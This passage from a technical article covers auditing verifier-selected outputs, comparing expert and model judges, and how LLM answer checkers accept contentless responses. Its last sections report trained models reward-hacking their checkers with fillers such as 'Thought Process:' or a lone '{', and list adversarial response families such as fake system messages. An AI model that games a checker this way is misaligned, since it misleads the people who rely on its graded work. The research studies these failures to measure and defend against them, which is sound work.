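The most direct design is to label the winners of repeated searches. If a team runs 300 searches of width 100 and 60 winners are wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of about 4.5 percentage points. The method requires no theory about scores, and it works for searches that revise earlier attempts or prune partial solutions. However, the 300 labels cover only one width, and the searches must generate 30,000 candidates.

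A stored pool of scored candidates can replace some of the repeated searches. *V-STaR* (2024) gives a formula for the average result over every subset of k candidates from the pool. The formula weights each candidate by the chance that a random subset contains it and nothing with a higher score. With a pool of 1,000 and k = 100, the top-scoring candidate has a weight of 10%, and the top 44 together have 99%, so the rest don't need labels. Averaging over subsets removes the randomness of drawing a subset from the pool, but a new pool could still give a noticeably different answer, because 1,000 candidates are only enough for ten non-overlapping searches of width 100.

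The next design labels more high-scoring candidates than a random sample would contain, then corrects for this by weighting each label. The weight is the chance that the search would submit the candidate, divided by the chance that the audit picks it. If the search would submit a candidate 2% of the time and the audit picks it 1% of the time, its label counts double. This method is called importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) also uses it, because in both cases ordinary sampling rarely encounters the event of interest.

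The difficulty is choosing how strongly to favour high scores. An audit concentrated on the top 1% would suit width 100 but give almost no information about width 2. Fitas samples each percentile in proportion to the largest weight it has at any width from 1 to N, a method he calls the envelope. For N = 100, an envelope audit with 500 labels puts about 118 of them in the top 1% of scores and 93 in the bottom half, whereas a random audit would put 5 in the top 1% and 250 in the bottom half. No label's weight exceeds 2.7 at any width, so the same labels can be used to estimate the error rate at every width without a few of them dominating the estimate.

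*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of estimating the average human verdict over a whole pool, which corresponds to a search width of one. Dividing the pool into score bands and labelling each in proportion to its size was hard to improve on. Moving labels to the bands where verdicts seemed likely to vary helped in some cases, but it increased the error when confident automatic scores disagreed with the human verdicts. An audit of selected outputs has to favour high scores because the search does, but it should not give a band fewer labels merely because the verifier appears certain about it.

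In the last design, the auditor generates candidates one at a time and labels a candidate only if it scores higher than all the previous ones. That candidate leads until another beats it, so its label gives the result at every search width in between. Suppose that in a run of 100 candidates, new leaders appear at candidates 1, 2, 7 and 40, and their labels are wrong, correct, correct and wrong. A search of width 1 would have returned a wrong answer, any width from 2 to 39 a correct one, and any width from 40 to 100 a wrong one.

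If the candidates are independent, the nth is equally likely to hold any rank among the first n, so it sets a new record with probability 1/n. Labeling each new record in a search of width 100 therefore takes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, labels. A hundred such searches need about 520 labels and provide 100 independent results at every width from 1 to 100. Unlike importance sampling, this method does not require the auditor to know the distribution of scores in advance. But with only 100 results per width, a 95% confidence band that covers all the widths at once extends about 20 percentage points either side of the estimate.

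### Labels grow with log N, candidates with N

Extending the record design to width 1,000 raises the number of labels per search from 5.2 to 7.5, while the number of candidates increases tenfold. Fitas proved that no audit based on independent candidates can avoid this pattern, even if it chooses each label in light of the previous ones. With T labels and M candidates, the smallest mean squared error that any method can guarantee at the worst width is of the order

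(1 + log N)/T + N/M.

The logarithm arises because nearby widths give nearly the same information. For any verifier, reliability at widths 100 and 110 can differ by at most 3.5 percentage points. Widths 100 and 1,000 depend on largely different candidates, roughly the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and a verifier that performs well on one group may perform poorly on the other. Each tenfold increase in width adds another group that needs its own labels.

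The linear term comes from generating candidates, not labeling them. If a defect affects only the top thousandth of scores, the auditor must generate about 1,000 candidates to see one example, even with unlimited labels.

The envelope needs about 270 labels and 10,000 candidates to keep the typical error within 5 percentage points at every width up to 100. For every width up to 1,000, it needs about 350 labels and 100,000 candidates. These figures assume that the auditor knows each candidate's percentile exactly. They suggest that expert time need not limit an audit of a very wide search, although generating enough candidates might.

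### A test on code

To compare the designs, Fitas used the programs for 82 of the HumanEval+ tasks, 8,200 per model. For each design, he simulated 2,000 audits with 500 labels each. In each audit, he estimated reliability at every width from 1 to 100 and recorded the largest error. The table gives the error that 95% of the audits stayed within, and the typical full width of a confidence band that covers all 100 widths at once.

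| Design | Maximum error, 8B | Maximum error, 70B | Band width, 8B | Band width, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 80% from the top 5% of scores, 20% random | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 80% from likely winners at width 100, 20% random | 0.078 | 0.056 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Envelope | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The envelope reduced the maximum error by 58% for the 8B model and 40% for the 70B model. Most of this gain doesn't require the theory, since taking 80% of the labels from the top 5% of scores achieved about four-fifths of the reduction for the 8B model and two-thirds for the 70B model. The envelope's clearer advantage is that its confidence bands are about half as wide.

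The bands matter if a team uses the results to choose a search width. The width with the best estimate often has an estimate that is too favorable by chance, so an ordinary 95% interval for that width would be overconfident. A band that covers all the widths at once remains valid whichever one the team chooses.

A team that has already chosen a search width can label a narrower range of scores. In a separate experiment, Fitas estimated best-of-100 reliability by labelling only candidates in the top 5% of scores, again with 500 labels. The 95th-percentile error was 0.049 for the 8B model and 0.035 for the 70B model, compared with 0.180 and 0.076 for random labelling. Candidates below the top 5% would win fewer than 1% of searches at that width.

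An audit that reports only the average over tasks would miss large losses on individual tasks. Across all 164 tasks, average reliability for the 8B model rose from 0.536 at width 1 to 0.715 at width 100, but it fell by more than one percentage point on ten tasks, and by 72 points on the worst. For the 70B model, it fell on four tasks, by up to 60 points. Fitas found the same pattern on 127 GSM8K problems, where the score was how often a candidate's final answer appeared in a separate sample. Average reliability for the 8B model rose from 0.768 at width 1 to 0.882 at width 4,096, but reliability fell on 14 problems, including one where it fell by 48 points. With this kind of score, a wider search is more likely to submit a wrong answer when that answer is the most common one.

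### Assumptions behind the estimates

The formulas require the candidates for a task to be independent, which they are when the generator produces each one from scratch, even if it often repeats itself. Step-by-step searches violate this requirement, as does giving the generator its earlier attempts or the verifier's feedback. In these cases, the only valid method is to run complete searches and label the outputs they select.

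The generator and verifier must also stay the same between the audit and the deployment. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how much can change when only the generator improves. In their GSM8K experiment, a solution had to meet several criteria to succeed, including putting the answer in the right format. Before further training, 30% of the generator's candidates succeeded, and selecting one of 16 raised the success rate to 73%. After training, 65% of candidates succeeded, but selection raised the rate only to 67%, which was lower than the rate with selection before training.

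A format verifier seemed excellent at distinguishing successes from failures before training, but no better than chance afterwards. It still recognised answers in the wrong format with 99.5% accuracy, but the improved generator rarely produced them, so nearly all the remaining failures had other causes. A new audit was necessary to find the new error rate, but its result would have been a poor reason to replace the verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each component on the failures it is supposed to catch, and keeping examples of those failures after the generator stops producing them.

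All three designs also assume every label is correct. If the labellers overlook the same flaws as the verifier, the audit will underestimate the error rate no matter how well the candidates are chosen.

The experimental evidence for the envelope is narrow. It comes from a preprint by a single author, Fitas, whose tests replay existing collections of candidates with known labels. He did not measure the savings in a new audit, with experts labelling fresh output. In the code data, a simulated search of width 100 draws repeatedly from only 100 stored programs per task. If no scores are tied, the top-scoring program wins 63% of these searches, so the "true" best-of-100 reliability depends heavily on one program per task. The results show how well 500 labels recover the reliability for that pool, which could differ for a new set of programs. But readers can check the reliability integral and the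 record count by hand, and Dorner and colleagues independently support the warning about extrapolation in a paper that has since appeared at a peer-reviewed conference.

### An audit recipe

The steps below use the record design, limited to a few widths. They suit a team that generates candidates independently and wants to know how the error rate changes as width increases to 100.

1. Before labelling anything, fix the generator, the verifier, the rule for breaking ties, the kind of tasks and the definition of "wrong". Choose the widths to report, for instance 1, 10 and 100.
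2. Draw 200 tasks at random from those the system will face, and run one search of width 100 on each. Save all 20,000 candidates with their scores and the order in which they appeared. Using many tasks is better than running many searches on a few, because the results should apply to new tasks.
3. In each search, find the candidate that was leading at each chosen width. The leader at width 10 is still ahead at width 100 one time in ten, so there are on average 2.8 different leaders per search, or 560 to label in total. If only width 100 matters, label the 200 winners. For threshold selection, label the first accepted candidate in each search, since it remains the submission at every larger width.
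4. Shuffle the candidates and hide their scores and positions from the labellers. Do not move labels between score bands after seeing early results unless the analysis allows for it. In one of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, where a first round of labels determined where the rest went, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.
5. For each width, divide the number of wrong leaders by the number of searches. (Under threshold selection, divide by the number of searches that had accepted a candidate by that width.) With 200 searches, a simple margin that covers all three widths at once is 11 percentage points either way. Exact binomial intervals are narrower when errors are rare. Halving the margin takes four times as many searches.
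6. List the searches in which a wrong candidate replaced a correct leader. Run several more searches on each of those tasks and label the winners, to separate bad luck from tasks on which a wider search reliably does harm.
7. Do not quote an error rate for any width above 100. Repeat the audit whenever the generator, the verifier or the mix of tasks changes, and keep the wrong winners as a permanent test set for later verifiers.

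## Deciding which accepted answers are wrong: human experts, stronger graders and extra tests

Every audit relies on a reference standard, which is the person, model or test suite whose verdicts it treats as correct. Any mistakes in those verdicts carry over into the estimated error rate. Experts and model judges who check the same kind of answer can report error rates that differ by a factor of two or more.

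### Three mathematicians recheck accepted answers

*Mining or Synthesis?* includes a human audit of accepted answers to mathematics problems. The researchers had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B write up to eight responses to each problem, and an answer checker compared the final answers with a reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to see both an accepted and a rejected response. In the first group, one of the first two responses passed and the other failed. In the second, the first two failed and at least one of the next two passed. In the third, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed.

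Three mathematics PhDs rechecked 100 accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group a response came from. Two language models rechecked 1,000 per group. The table gives the share of accepted responses that each called wrong.

| Auditor | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
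| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The checker had already matched each final answer to the reference, so most of these verdicts must be about the reasoning. The models had instructions to fail any response with a material mathematical error, an unjustified jump or a right answer without a reliable derivation. The paper describes the experts' task only as re-evaluating correctness, so the experts may have applied a different standard from the models.

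One of the paper's case studies asks for a and 1/b, where a is the integer part of √2 and b is its decimal part. An accepted response works out that 1/b is about 2.42, degenerates into strings of unrelated words, and then gives 2.414 as its final answer. The reference answer is also flawed because it contains only the second value, √2 + 1. An expert who expects both values might fail even a well-reasoned response that matches the reference.

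With 100 responses per group, the 95% intervals for the experts' figures are roughly 19–38%, 26–45% and 39–59%. The 21-point rise from the first group to the last is too large to be sampling error, but the middle group could plausibly have the same rate as the first. Only one expert read each response, so the audit cannot measure how often the experts would have disagreed.

The groups contain different problems, so the rise reflects which kinds of problems have late acceptances. It doesn't show that more attempts make the accepted answers to a given problem worse. The grouping also leaves out every problem on which the first two responses both passed. These are presumably the easiest problems, so the share of all accepted responses that were wrong was probably below 28%.

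### What the model judges missed

Both judges' estimates showed the same upward trend but were much lower than the experts'. Estimates from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the stronger judge on this task, were 42%, 53% and 50% of the experts' figure in the three groups, and those from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were about a quarter of it. Because these proportions stay roughly constant, the absolute shortfall is largest on the hardest problems. For the stronger judge, it was 16, 17 and 25 percentage points.

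The judges and the experts read different samples, and some of the responses that the judges failed may have been sound, so these proportions don't show what share of the bad responses each judge caught. Even if all of the stronger judge's objections were right, after discarding the responses it failed in the hardest group, about a third of the remainder (25 of every 76) would still be wrong. With the weaker judge, 42% of the remainder would be wrong.

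Wang and colleagues compared models with human annotators on the same 453 responses, all chosen by searches of width 256. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its objections that were right with the share of bad responses it caught. Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o did poorly.

Newer judges can do well on one set of errors and badly on another. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, asked two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to rate programs that had passed a benchmark's tests, without running them. On programs by a much smaller model, they rated a correct program above a wrong one about 89% and 79% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. On programs they had written themselves, the figures were 62% and 64%. When the two judges swapped programs, the figures were between 59% and 64%, which suggests that the errors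 were hard to spot even for a judge that hadn't written them.

Zhang labels this part of the work exploratory. It covers two judges on one benchmark, and most of the wrong programs came from tasks with no correct program for comparison. A judge could therefore score well partly by recognising tasks with poor tests. Still, a judge's success on a weak generator's errors is not enough to qualify it as a reference standard for a strong generator.

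### Why an earlier check found mostly valid reasoning

In 2024, a research team read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems, three per problem, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the reference answer. They grouped the problems by how often the model did so in 10,000 attempts.

| Attempts reaching the reference answer | Solutions read | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Wrong reference answer |
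|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the problem whose reference answer was wrong, 4 of the 42 solutions (10%) in the two hardest groups had invalid reasoning. If the solutions are independent, the 95% interval is about 3% to 23%, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the difference from 49%.

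The rarity of right answers doesn't either. For each problem in the hardest group of the Qwen3-8B audit, the first four responses failed and at least one of the next four passed. This pattern is most likely when about 16% of responses pass. Many of the GSM8K problems in the two hardest groups were about that hard, or harder, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

A better explanation is that problems differ in how easily bad reasoning can lead to the right answer. Suppose a fraction v of attempts reach the right answer by valid reasoning and a fraction g reach it some other way. The false share, meaning the share of right answers reached without valid reasoning, is g/(g + v). If v is 5%, the false share is 9% when g is 0.5% and 50% when g is 5%. A GSM8K answer is a number computed in a few arithmetic steps, and most mistakes change it. In competition mathematics, a model can often guess the answer from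 small cases or a convenient assumption, as it did in many of the solutions that Mang and colleagues' annotators classified.

Wang and colleagues found differences between tasks and between models that fit this explanation. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B with best-of-256 search, the share of right answers with bad reasoning increased with the difficulty of the benchmark. On AIME problems, general-purpose models had a higher share than models trained for mathematics, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model had a lower share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The Llama models more often skipped steps or relied on unjustified assumptions. One Llama response to an AIME problem lists seven steps under headings, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carries out none of them before giving the correct answer, 245.

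Accuracy generally rose as the search width grew to 256, whether the answer checker or the annotators measured it, but the gap between the two measurements remained. The gap was larger still for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N attempts gives the right answer. Part of the apparent room for a better verifier therefore consisted of answers that the checker marked right but a careful verifier should reject.

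Definitions also matter, because a GSM8K solution has little to justify beyond its arithmetic, while a competition solution can contain only true statements and still fail by omitting the main argument. *Mining or Synthesis?* also ran Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off, which may have led the model to skip more steps.

Annotators can disagree even when they follow a written standard. One of Wang and colleagues' examples of a false positive is a solution that needs the integer part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 and computes the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847. The integer part is 3 either way, so a lenient annotator could have passed the solution under the paper's exemption for minor errors.

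The GSM8K check also found an error in the answer key. It affected three solutions, all to one of the five problems that the model "solved" least often. If these three count as false positives, the share of bad acceptances for those five problems rises from 1 in 12 to 4 in 15. A model that usually solves a problem correctly will rarely match a wrong key, so problems with wrong keys look hard and turn up among the late acceptances.

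### Eight judges are not eight independent checks

A team that cannot afford experts might take a majority vote among several model judges. The vote helps only as far as the judges make different mistakes, and Iyengar's eight judges often made the same ones. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. If each had erred independently at their average rate, that share would have been about 15%.

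Iyengar describes each candidate by a propensity q, the chance that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. A majority vote makes the more likely verdict on each candidate even more likely. Moving from one call to a majority of nine lowers a wrong answer's chance of passing from 30% to 10% if its propensity is 0.3, but raises it from 80% to 98% if its propensity is 0.8. With unlimited calls, the vote accepts every candidate with a propensity above 0.5 and rejects every candidate below it.

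This is why nine calls left average precision on MATH-500 almost unchanged but raised it on GPQA. On MATH-500, precision fell on 61% of the problems, and the share of problems the search solved changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter. Precision rose on 86% of the questions, and the share the search solved rose by 1.2 percentage points at width 4 and 4.8 at width 64.

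The judges' average error rates do not fully predict whether voting will help, because the result depends on how often most of them accept the same wrong answer. Measuring this requires labelled wrong answers from the same task.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about two effective votes. In the usual formula for correlated measurements, n judges with an average correlation r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to two when r is about 0.44, and at that correlation adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above about 2.3.

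Some teams send experts only the outputs on which the judges disagree. This reduces the number of expert labels needed, but it cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. The experts should also read a random sample of the outputs that every judge accepted.

### Larger test suites as the reference standard

For programs, researchers often use a larger test suite as the reference standard. MBPP has about three tests per task, while its extension MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra tests.

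If the extra tests are right, this figure is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Gupta and Joshi's description can be read as a false-positive rate, which would instead divide by the number of all programs that fail the extra tests.

The extra tests are often wrong. Zhang then trained the same model with the original tests as its reward, and examined all 2,821 recorded programs that earned the reward but failed the extra tests. Only 1,342 (47.6%) were confirmed wrong. The 95% interval is wide (36% to 61%) because the failures cluster by task. Some of the other programs were correct, but a defective test rejected them. Others failed on inputs that violated the task's conditions, followed a different convention from the one the tests expected, or ran out of time.

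The 47.6% describes programs that the model wrote during training, while the 15.3% describes samples from before training, so halving the 15.3% would not give the true error rate. Zhang's adjusted figure for the earlier samples, which excludes known artefacts, is 13.7%.

The false alarms were also unevenly distributed across tasks. When Zhang gave every task equal weight, an average of 81% of a task's failing programs were wrong, compared with 47.6% when every program had equal weight. A few tasks with defective tests must therefore have produced many false alarms. An auditor can find many of these by reading a few programs from each of the tasks where the two test suites disagree most often.

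Deciding which programs were really wrong took several attempts. In a first blind check of 24 programs, 8 verdicts depended on flaws in the tests. In a second check, later evidence overturned the verdicts on 6 of 20 programs that had counted as confirmed errors. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for each task, and a human adjudicator signed them. As the rules accumulated, the estimated share of genuine errors fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. Each new rule could only lower the estimate, so it may still be too high if some defective tests remain undiscovered.

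Zhang warns that when every program fails a test, the programs may all share one misunderstanding of the task, so the failures alone don't show that the test is broken. The same audit on two other small models gave shares of 45% and 63%, although the second had less scrutiny.

The team that checked the GSM8K solutions found similar defects in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with relatively thorough tests. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct failed the dataset's tests. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, because a program created them by altering existing inputs.

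Errors in the larger suite can also distort comparisons between generators. Suppose the original tests pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones, and the larger suite wrongly fails 2% of the correct programs. The measured false-positive rate is then 5.2% for a weak generator that gets 10% of its programs right and 19.5% for a strong generator that gets 90% right, although the true rate is 5% in both cases. The strong generator writes so few wrong programs that the correct programs failed by the larger suite outnumber the wrong programs passed by the original tests.

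Iyengar found that false-positive rates rise with the generator's ability, but used extended tests as the ground truth, so part of that rise may come from errors in those tests. An inspection like Zhang's, covering programs by both weak and strong models, would show how much of the rise those errors explain.

### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

If an auditor's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the result. Let w be the true share of selected outputs that are wrong. The auditor flags a fraction d of the wrong outputs and, by mistake, a fraction e of the right ones. The share of outputs that it flags is then

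x = dw + e(1 − w),

which rearranges to

w = (x − e) / (d − e).

Gupta and Joshi use the first relation to describe how a verifier's errors distort rewards. The second is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a model judge flags 60 of 300 selected outputs, or 20%. To calibrate it, the team runs it on 200 outputs that experts have labelled. The judge flags 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 4 of the 100 right ones, so d is 0.50 and e is 0.04. The corrected error rate is (0.20 − 0.04)/(0.50 − 0.04), or about 35%.

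The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. The margin grows from about 4.5 percentage points for the raw figure of 20% to about 13 for the corrected figure, because the estimates of d and e are uncertain and dividing by 0.46 more than doubles every error in the numerator. The estimate is useless if d and e are nearly equal, and it is negative if x is below e.

If experts had labelled 200 of the selected outputs directly, they would have estimated the 35% to within about 7 points. The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly when the calibration labels already exist or can be reused for many audits. Zhang cites a 2024 proof that, whatever correction is used, a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

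Human auditors make errors too. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on individual reasoning steps, are wrong. If the experts in *Mining or Synthesis?* missed 10% of the bad responses and wrongly failed 5% of the good ones, the corrected shares of bad responses would be 27%, 35% and 52%, close to the reported 28%, 35% and 49%. Errors of that size would not change the audit's overall result, as long as they were equally common in all three groups.

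### When the auditor shares the verifier's blind spots

The correction assumes that d and e are the same on the selected outputs as on the calibration outputs. Selection can break this assumption because the verifier has already accepted every wrong output that reaches the audit.

Suppose that half of the generator's wrong answers contain obvious errors, which any judge catches 90% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which any judge catches 10% of the time. Each judge then catches 50% of wrong answers overall. If one judge serves as the verifier and another as the auditor, the verifier accepts 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 90% of those with subtle ones, so 90% of the wrong answers it accepts contain subtle errors. The auditor catches only 18% of these accepted wrong answers, even though the two judges' decisions are independent given the type of error.

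If 35% of the selected outputs are wrong and the auditor also flags 4% of the right ones, it flags about 9% of all selected outputs. A team that corrects this figure with the 50% detection rate measured on typical answers will report an error rate of 11%. Selecting the top-scoring output could make the mismatch worse, because it favours the wrong answers that the verifier scores highest.

Real judges' error rates shift at least this much. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Zhou and colleagues in which the share of wrong solutions that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator became stronger. The judge wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct solutions on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. Wide searches add mostly hard tasks to the submissions, so calibrating on a random mix of tasks could misstate both d and e. These measurements compare generators and difficulty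 levels, so they don't isolate the effect of selection on a fixed set of tasks.

The safest remedy is to calibrate on the selected outputs. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 20% of them. The experts would relabel a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones. If 87% of the first sample and 22% of the second are wrong, the error rate is 0.20 × 0.87 + 0.80 × 0.22, or 35%. This calculation doesn't assume that the judge's error rates on other outputs also hold for the selected ones.

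Experts still have to read outputs that the judge considered sound, because half of the errors are among them. A judge this weak reduces the margin of error only slightly. With 200 expert labels, divided between the groups in proportion to their size, the margin is about 6.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 without the judge.

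## Answer checkers misled by formatting, filler and hedging

Some answer checkers built on language models accept responses that contain no answer, such as a single colon. Their task is easier than finding an error in a competition solution, because they are given the reference answer and only need to decide whether the response's final answer matches it.

Developers use language models to check answers because rule-based checkers are too strict. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that three popular rule-based checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers, depending on the checker and the dataset. In one case the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°, which a language model can recognise as the same angle.

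### How a response without an answer can pass

A model-based checker is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer, and either the full response or a final answer that a program extracted from it. The checker is prompted to judge whether the answer matches the reference, and it outputs yes or no, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. It can output "yes" without comparing the answers, because the comparison is only an instruction in its prompt.

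Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest one reason a checker may accept a response with no content. A capable model may solve the question itself, find that its own answer matches the reference, and accept the response whatever it contains. They occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this and suspect that other large models do too. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt. The share of contentless responses that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation.

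A different failure occurred in a training run by Huang and colleagues, where the checker accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as the answer to 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30. The reference answer was 0.3. The checker's written reasoning described the brace as a set containing only the number 0.3, which came from the reference, and then treated that set as equivalent to the number itself.

### Ten responses without an answer

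Zhao and colleagues paired ten fixed responses with about 18,000 questions. Four of the responses were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, past AIME competitions, NaturalReasoning and Multi-subject RLVR, a set covering many school and university subjects. The researchers prompted the general-purpose judges to answer no if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

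For each judge, the table shows the share of contentless responses it accepted, averaged over all ten responses and five datasets, and its highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one dataset. General-Verifier, Omni-Judge and Multi-sub RM are models trained specifically to check answers.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Response and dataset with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
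| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
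| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

The weaknesses vary erratically by response and dataset. On MATH, General-Verifier accepted a blank space for 66.8% of the problems but a full stop for only 1.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the blank space for more than half of the MATH and AIME problems, but never on Multi-subject RLVR. GPT-4o accepted it for 35.9% of the GSM8K problems and a lone colon for 24.4%. (The paper's text gives "up to 35%" for punctuation such as a colon, but its results table shows that figure for the blank space.) A team that tried one or two such responses on one dataset could easily conclude that its checker was sound.

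These are false-positive rates, since a response with no answer is wrong by any standard. But they describe contentless responses only, so they are not comparable with a checker's false-positive rate on ordinary wrong answers. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B did well. It agreed with human verdicts on 500 responses almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

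A test on ordinary answers rarely includes one with no content. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 responses from a small Qwen model and found only 19 that consisted mainly of filler or other known misleading patterns. At that rate, an audit of 300 random responses would have about a 3% chance of including even one.

### What happens in training

Search over a few hundred candidates would seldom find such rare responses either. Training can find them, because each accepted response makes similar ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the checker that supplied the reward. During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with "Thought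 Process:" and another 5% with one of twelve similar openers. The checker marked about 90% of the responses correct, so nearly all the responses it accepted were wrong.

Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with rewards from several different checkers. In runs with a model-based checker, that checker judged only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the model-based checker, the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when it trained with the rule-based checker alone.

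They then fine-tuned the checker to improve it, using about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. Although both measures improved, training with the checker went worse. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to submit "{" or long strings of random characters. Even its best checkpoint before the collapse averaged only 55.6%.

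The same fine-tuned checker failed on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics collection, the best result was 55.5%, against 58.7% with rules alone. After training on general science questions, the model scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with rules alone. On the science questions, the reward began to diverge from GPT-4o's verdicts after only about 200 steps. GPT-4o also accepts some contentless responses, so the true gaps may have been larger than measured.

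In later tests, the original checker (before fine-tuning) also accepted many contentless responses, but the trained model did not exploit this weakness. So a checker's acceptance rates alone do not predict which pattern a model will find.

### Thirteen families of misleading responses

To measure the weaknesses directly, Huang and colleagues defined 13 families of misleading responses, including lone symbols, random characters, verdicts wrapped in web markup, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages. They paired one response from each family with each of 471 mathematics problems. The table shows acceptance rates for four families and the average across all 13. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is the checker they fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

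| Checker | Lone symbols | Random characters | Verdict in markup | Claim with a supposed reason | All 13 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 26.3% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 13.6% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | 15.5% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 7.2% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
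| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 23.8% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning made the checker more accurate on real answers but raised the average from 12.3% to 18.8%. Formatting alone may also matter. Qwen2.5-14B accepted a bare verdict word such as "Correct" for 0.4% of problems, but accepted 16.4% of responses with a verdict in markup. The marked-up responses also used different wording, so the markup may not explain the whole difference.

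xVerify is what Huang and colleagues call a discriminative checker, meaning that it gives a verdict directly. The others are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that this reasoning gives a misleading response more opportunity to steer the verdict, and that training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect teaches a checker to ignore irrelevant text. A training run supports the comparison. With xVerify-3B as the second checker, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts through 550 steps, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7% without a collapse.

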